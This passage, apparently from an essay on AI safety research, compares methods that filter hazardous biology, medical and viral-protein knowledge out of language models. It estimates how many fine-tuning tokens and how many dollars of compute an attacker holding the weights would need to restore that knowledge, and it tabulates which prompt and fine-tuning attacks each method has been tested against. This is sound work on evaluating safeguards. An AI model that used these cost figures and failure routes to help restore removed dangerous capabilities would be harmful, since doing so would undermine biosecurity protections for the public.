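The factor of 20 for gradient ascent in *DETER* is relative to document filtering, the factor of 13 for token removal in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* is relative to RMU, and O'Brien and colleagues' factor of more than ten is relative to earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Because these baselines differ, the three numbers can't be used to rank the methods.

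Two other measures are easier to interpret. One is the attack's share of pretraining tokens, and the other is its computing cost. For models like these, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

6 × parameters × fine-tuning tokens.

At the protein study's prices, 10¹⁸ operations cost about $3.30. The table uses this rate for the medical models and Maiwald and colleagues' estimates for the other two.

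| Model and method | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, document filtering, 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | $0.002 |
| Medicine, filtering with ascent, 1 billion parameters | 2.09 million | 0.010% | $0.04 |
| Hazardous biology, document filtering, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million, without full recovery | 0.055% | About $50 |
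| Viral proteins, strictest filter, 3 billion parameters | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

In this case, making the attack 20 times harder raised its cost from a fifth of a cent to four cents. These amounts exclude the search for the best settings, which could easily cost more than the successful run. If ascent had the same relative effect on the 3-billion-parameter protein model, it would raise the cost of an attack from $80 to about $1,600, but nobody has tested this.

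Measuring an attack as a share of pretraining can also be misleading. If a developer trained the medical model on 100 times as much text and the attacker still needed the same number of papers, the share would fall a hundredfold even though the attack would be no easier.

### Attackers with and without the weights

None of these figures apply to someone who can only write prompts. Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's own service can train it further, but the company can inspect their data and refuse suspicious jobs. O'Brien and colleagues think suppression after pretraining could plausibly work only where users must go through interfaces that the developer monitors.

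Researchers have tested the methods against very different attackers. A dash in the table means that none of the experiments above included that kind of attack.

| Method | Attacker who can only write prompts | Attacker who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Solved examples, optimised strings, passages containing the answer | Fine-tuning on harmless and hazardous text, altered activations |
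| Token filtering | – | Fine-tuning on medical papers |
| Filtering with gradient ascent | – | Fine-tuning on medical papers |
| Gradient routing | – | Fine-tuning on harmless text and on the removed subject |
| Control tags | Automated red-teaming, optimised strings | Fine-tuning on harmless text, altered activations |
| Unlikelihood and loss weighting | Automated red-teaming | – |

The gaps matter because resistance to one attacker is little evidence of resistance to another. Document filtering is weak against prompts that contain the answer, and token filtering and ascent could be too, since both leave a model able to use information in its prompt. Maiwald and colleagues raise a similar concern about protein models that look up related sequences before making a prediction. If users can add viral proteins to the collection being searched, they may not need to fine-tune the model to restore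 the removed knowledge.

### Does the price matter if the data are public?

The amount of computing required may understate how hard it is to restore removed knowledge, mainly because an attacker also needs the right data and enough skill to train a model without ruining it. In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Stephen Casper, one of O'Brien's co-authors, said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The protein results show that this claim is too strong in general. A filtered model can acquire the missing ability when someone gives it the missing data, so its protection depends heavily on how hard those data are to get.

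Restoring removed knowledge may also cost more in larger models. If a model with 300 billion parameters needed 1.3 billion tokens, like the most expensive case in the protein study, the compute would cost roughly $8,000. That might deter someone acting on a whim. Filtering also makes a difference for people who download a model and never try to undo its safeguards, who are probably most users.

Most viral sequences are already in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing data, though they accept that it could be substantial in other fields. Even $8,000 is little to a government or a well-funded group. The cost also has to be paid only once, because the first person to restore an open model can publish the new weights for others to download. A safeguard that deters almost all attackers may therefore stop protecting anyone after one succeeds.

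For published science, the second argument is stronger, because tens or even thousands of dollars of computing won't stop a determined attacker who can download the data.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mostly at those families. A model therefore does not easily work out one family's proteins from another's, so withholding new data on a dangerous family could limit what future models learn about it. They suggest restricting access to such data, or to the models themselves, because filtering alone is not a robust safeguard. Neither restriction would affect sequences and model weights that people have already copied.
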